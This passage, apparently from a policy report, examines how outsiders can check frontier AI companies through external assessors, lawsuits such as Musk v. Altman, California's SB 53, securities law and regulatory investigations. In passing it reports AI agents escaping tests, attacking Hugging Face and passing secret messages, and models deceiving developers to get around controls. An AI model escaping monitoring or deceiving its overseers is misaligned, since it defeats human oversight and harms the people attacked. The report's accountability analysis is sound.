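Anthropic's rules on external review have no end date, but they are part of a voluntary policy that its board can change after consulting the trust. The trust got its power to approve reviewers through one such change, and a later one could remove it. Anthropic can also end METR's access as an embedded assessor whenever it wants.

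Neither company can take back what an assessor has already published or easily hide a withdrawal from a programme it has announced by name. If METR left Anthropic soon after a harsh review, for example, people would notice. Continuing access therefore works like an installment cost, a sacrifice the company has to keep making, and outsiders learn something each time it does. A multi-year agreement with a financial penalty for ending it early would bind the leaders more firmly than either company's present arrangements.

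### Reading an assessment

Four questions will reveal most of the weaknesses of an assessment, whoever carried it out.

1. Who chose the questions? Compare them with the most worrying thing already known about the company. If the assessor wasn't allowed to look into that, a good result on another subject says little about it.
2. What did the company refuse? A good report lists the requests the company turned down. Without such a list, a reader can't tell whether the assessor found no problem or never got to look.
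3. Who could edit the text? Removing a trade secret from the evidence is very different from softening a conclusion. If the company revised its own report after the review, find the original review.
4. Could the assessor have published an unfavourable result? The best proof is an unfavourable result that it did publish, under the same terms.

| Question | OpenAI's 2025 contracts | METR on misalignment, October 2026 | METR on research speed, November 2026 | Transluce's pilot |
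|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | Assessors used their own methods on a particular capability | METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's report | The subject came from a threshold in Anthropic's policy | The subject is OpenAI's own tests |
| What did the company refuse? | Disclosure of the contract's terms | METR saw only the internal report | Publication of most of the key evidence | Publication of results on internal-only models; Transluce will list other refusals |
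| Who could edit the text? | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could redact or veto it, but made no redactions | Anthropic redacted non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Could an unfavourable result appear? | Only with OpenAI's approval | Yes, and one did | Yes, for the main conclusions | Yes, for released models, but still untested |

Anthropic deserves some credit for the October review, since it could have blocked publication of a review that called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. But the public sees only the reviews that companies allow to be published, and may never learn that an unannounced review existed. Apollo and Transluce announced their reports in advance. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027 and Apollo's four months in the spring, so if no report follows, outsiders will know whom to ask.

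## Compelling disclosure through courts, regulators and securities law

METR and Transluce gained access to Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. Courts and regulators can, without a company's consent, order it to hand over documents and make its executives answer questions. Securities law also requires any company that sells shares to the public to publish a good deal about itself.

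Compelled disclosures are usually better evidence than what a company volunteers. An executive who lies under oath can go to prison, which is a stronger deterrent than the embarrassment of being caught exaggerating in an interview. If a company destroys documents, a judge may tell the jury to assume they were damaging. Many of the documents also date from years earlier, when the people writing them didn't expect outsiders to read them. An opponent chooses the questions, so executives can't steer the conversation towards subjects they have prepared.

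Requests that companies can refuse yield less information than legal demands. In August 2026 House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic asking how the companies' agents had escaped from tests and who had been monitoring them. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the letters sought detail the companies had been reluctant to volunteer. The Democrats were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. OpenAI replied, but the Democrats later complained that it had left out two employees' warnings about monitoring. Lawyers in a lawsuit could have demanded those warnings and questioned the executives who received them.

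### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business that enriched them. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, or using donated money for something other than its charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. He also wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

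In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's main claims go to trial, including one for fraud (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026). The fraud claim would have required proof that someone meant to deceive Musk, but it was no longer part of the case when the jury reached its decision.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim (The American Bazaar). The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the breach-of-trust claim (Local News Matters).

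OpenAI won, but nobody ruled on whether its leaders had abandoned its mission, a question Michigan Public (2026) said the jury "sidestepped". The verdict therefore doesn't prove that Altman and Brockman behaved well, nor did a court find them in the wrong and then let them off on a technicality.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*), but public reports don't make clear whether he has filed. He would probably struggle, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding in this case (Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The law professor Shubha Ghosh also doubted that a challenge would succeed, telling reporters that such findings can be appealed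 only in very rare circumstances (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*).

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of Brockman's private journal. Nobody knew the journal existed until January 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

The important entries date from late 2017, when the founders were arguing about OpenAI's structure and who would control it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that another board member told Musk that September that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure. In an entry that Fortune (2026) dates to the same month, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that he could not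 say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". The law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), which reproduced that part of her order, pointed out that some other readings are innocent. Someone who writes that a statement would be a lie may be deciding not to make it. But if Fortune has the sequence right, Brockman had already given the assurance, and he was at least letting Musk rely on something he himself doubted. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, about sixteen months later.

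The journal also shows that Brockman was thinking about money. At trial he disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to the Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). That is about thirty times the sum he had asked himself about. This doesn't mean money was his main motive, since many people want both to do good and to get rich.

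Musk's lawyers picked these passages because they helped his case. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) calls them cherry-picked and gives an example of selective quotation. Musk's filing said he had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", but a longer extract showed him discussing a change to an ordinary or public benefit corporation. OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish. The journal was under seal when the judge quoted from it, so readers could not check either side against the full text.

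Selecting lines from a long journal can make even an honest executive look bad. Suppose an honest executive keeps a 300-page journal, and each page has a 1% chance of containing a sentence that would look bad in court. The chance of finding at least one such sentence is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so finding one is very weak evidence against the executive. Brockman's entries deserve more weight because they concern the exact assurance Musk had received, and Brockman wrote them within weeks of it.

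The subject of a lawsuit also determines which documents lawyers look for. The judge ruled that the danger of human extinction from AI was outside the scope of the trial, so three weeks of testimony revealed little about how OpenAI makes safety decisions, apart from Zico Kolter's evidence that his committee had delayed two models. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors testified they had dismissed Altman in 2023 over his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, a more specific explanation than the board gave at the time. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so," an answer that both honest and dishonest people would give.

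### The plaintiff under oath

Musk had a competitive interest in the suit because he owned xAI, a rival of OpenAI, and the remedies he wanted might have crippled OpenAI. OpenAI attributes the suit to jealousy, regret and a wish to derail a competitor. Musk's motives don't change what Brockman wrote in 2017, but they are a reason to be careful about how his lawyers interpreted it.

OpenAI's lawyers also cross-examined Musk. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk conceded he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms". He also admitted that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. xAI discloses little, and outsiders may learn more about it from that cross-examination than from its safety framework.

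Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive evidence in two weeks of testimony and suggested that the case depended on which man the jurors believed. The evidence about money depended less on anyone's character.

### Altman's stakes in other companies

Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Reuters still describes him as having no direct stake. A listener could have concluded that he gained little from the company's growth. At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Those holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025.

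| Company | Altman's stake | Its dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power | $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future energy, then talks about a larger one |
| Stripe, a financial software company | $633 million | A business deal |
| Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing company | $258 million | A business deal |
| Cerebras, a chip maker | $3.2 million | A computing deal worth $10 billion |

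Some of this was already public. For example, regulatory filings had shown his stake in Reddit, which was worth over $600 million when the company listed in 2024. He had sold the stake by the end of 2025. The trial added a single list with values.

Cerebras matters least to Altman's own finances, even though *OpenAI Report Card* puts its contract at $20 billion. Helion matters most. It has no revenue, so a large order from OpenAI could greatly increase its value, and Altman would benefit if OpenAI decided that it needed far more electricity. He testified that he had been "recused from it on both sides" in the 2024 deal and did not sign it. But he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it. Recusal stops a chief executive from voting, but the others making the decision still know what he owns.

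Brockman disclosed shares in Cerebras and Helion (The American Bazaar) and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Musk's lawyers argued that these ties might compromise Brockman's independence from Altman. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the director Adam D'Angelo also held shares in Cerebras, and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. Directors who had to judge whether Altman's conflicts were under control therefore had some of the same conflicts themselves, though this doesn't prove that anyone made a bad deal for OpenAI.

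### What the states require

Lawsuits reveal only what is relevant to a particular dispute, while state laws on frontier AI require every large developer to make the same disclosures each year.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. Such a company must:

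- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with the reasons;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally;
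- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes, based on Mowshowitz's figure.

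The law's ban on false statements is the most useful part for anyone judging a company's leaders. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a court might have to examine what an executive knew when reassuring the public.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether their secret messages met the second definition. If they did, OpenAI's report was due by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after it announced that its models were responsible. The public could not check whether OpenAI filed one, because these reports are exempt from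 California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Until then, outsiders will mostly have to rely on regulators, employees and their own reading to learn whether a company follows its framework.

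### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced the first prominent accusation under SB 53 five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required protections against a High-risk model pursuing its own goals, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It argued that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework.

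OpenAI denied this. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for a model that could also act independently over long periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

To settle the dispute, someone would have to establish what the clause meant before the release, whether the model had the extra ability, and which protections OpenAI had in place. OpenAI's reading of the clause is possible, but it relies on unclear wording that the company wrote itself. Its defence is also only as good as its tests for long-term independence, since weak tests for an ability will usually find no evidence of it.

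Not For Private Gain cites the allegation as a reason to question OpenAI's compliance, but no court or regulator is known to have ruled on it. California's attorney general has not announced a case over the model. His November suit concerns the Hugging Face attack and relies on other laws. A commitment record should keep the allegation, marked as disputed, and include both readings of the clause.

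In May 2026, three months after the accusation, OpenAI published the narrower Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The timing does not prove a connection, since the company also had to satisfy European rules, but shorter promises had an obvious legal advantage.

Suppose that each clause in a framework carries a 5% chance of an accidental breach in a given year. A company with ten clauses has a 40% chance of breaking at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a company with four has a 19% chance. The first company may be much safer, yet it is about twice as likely to end up in court. Sincere and insincere leaders feel the same pressure to commit to less, because neither can guarantee that thousands of employees will never make a mistake. The fine is too small to explain much caution by itself. An official finding of a breach would probably hurt more, because it would alarm customers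 and other plaintiffs could cite it.

SB 53 limits the problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, security and internal use, but companies decide how strict to be on each. Lawmakers could set minimum standards, or reduce penalties for a company that reports its own breach of a demanding rule.

*OpenAI Report Card* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for a stronger SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits. Its objection is that OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary. The objection is fair, but a law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so even a purely commercial company would have a reason to prefer a law to voluntary reforms.

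### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic took on further duties when it listed its shares in November 2026. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue if the registration documents contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to keep them from being misleading. They do not have to prove intent. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. For most other statements, such as those in an interview or a blog post, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

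A listed company must also publish annual and quarterly reports, which its chief executive and finance chief certify, and disclose certain major events within four business days. It must describe the main risks to its business, but companies tend to list every risk they can think of, so an alarming entry may reflect only legal caution. A company can mislead investors, however, by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on those grounds, after Google had found a flaw that exposed users' private data and had not disclosed it. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

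The government does not guarantee that a prospectus is true. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its draft prospectus that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

The next table sets some of Anthropic's public statements beside what it told investors.

| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and profit | Its leaders say they will put safety first when the two conflict | Directors must "balance" stockholders' interests, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects |
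| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A body with a majority of the board's seats in its gift | It "generally" elects that majority, but has no authority over strategy or daily management |
| AI speeding up AI research | In August, "not yet by a factor of 2" | On 10 November, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy had been met |

The first two rows are consistent. The cover of the prospectus states a legal minimum, which directors who always put safety first might still satisfy. But the cover contains no promise to put safety first, so stockholders could not use it to sue Anthropic for breaking one.

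The last row is the best evidence that going public can lead a company to disclose information. Anthropic made that filing nine days before its shares began trading, apparently without a separate announcement. The company may have changed its assessment since August. It may also have worried that investors would later accuse it of hiding something they would have wanted to know. A listed company's filings are therefore worth reading as well as its blog.

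Securities law protects investors, so a falsehood is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A falsehood about a danger that falls entirely on other people may not be material. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements such as "we are committed to safety" because they think no reasonable investor would rely on them.

Alphabet and Meta have for years had to report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or executive had a material interest. OpenAI is still private, but is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner, and would then have the same duty. Outsiders needed a lawsuit to get the list of Altman's holdings, but if OpenAI lists, they could expect to find the important deals in an annual filing. Ten Republican attorneys general have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before it lists, because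 of Altman's investments. The commission declined to comment.

### Investigations in progress

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic. These demands work much like subpoenas, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of a wider inquiry into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk.

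The FTC is not known to have announced any findings by early December. Receiving a demand is no sign of guilt, and what the companies hand over normally stays confidential unless the FTC brings a case. The FTC can find a claim deceptive without proving intent to deceive, so a finding against Anthropic or OpenAI might establish that a safety claim was false without showing whether the company's leaders believed it. Readers can check whether Anthropic's final prospectus mentions the demand, which the company received twelve days before it filed the first draft.

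California is further along. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in September that his office was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and he sued OpenAI in November. No court is known to have ruled on his allegations. The suit gives him stronger tools than his earlier subpoenas, because he can question witnesses under oath and ask a judge to punish OpenAI if it withholds evidence. If the case gets that far, the testimony and evidence could show who knew about the agents' messages in May and June. OpenAI's technical report and its promises of better monitoring have not made that clear.

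The House oversight committee asked Altman in May for OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest. The committee's majority can issue subpoenas if it finds the answers inadequate.

### Beyond the law's reach

Courts can't order people to hand over a record of their motives if they never wrote one. Brockman's journal was a lucky find, and executives at every frontier AI company now know that opposing lawyers may read a journal aloud to a jury. Some will stop keeping notes or switch to disappearing messages. A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it has no general duty to record its leaders' motives before then. The next case may therefore produce less evidence of intent than this one did, even if the leaders have more to hide.

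Evidence can also come too late to use. Brockman wrote his most quoted entries in 2017, and the public learned of them in January 2026, three months after two attorneys general had let OpenAI restructure. By then the entries were better evidence of how the company began than of how it would behave next. Musk himself lost because he had waited too long to sue.

A settlement can end a case before anyone testifies. In September 2026 Apple settled with SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, which had sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in the iPhone. OpenAI, which was still a defendant, filed an emergency motion to see the terms, arguing that they might undermine the remaining claims against it (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The judge refused, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).
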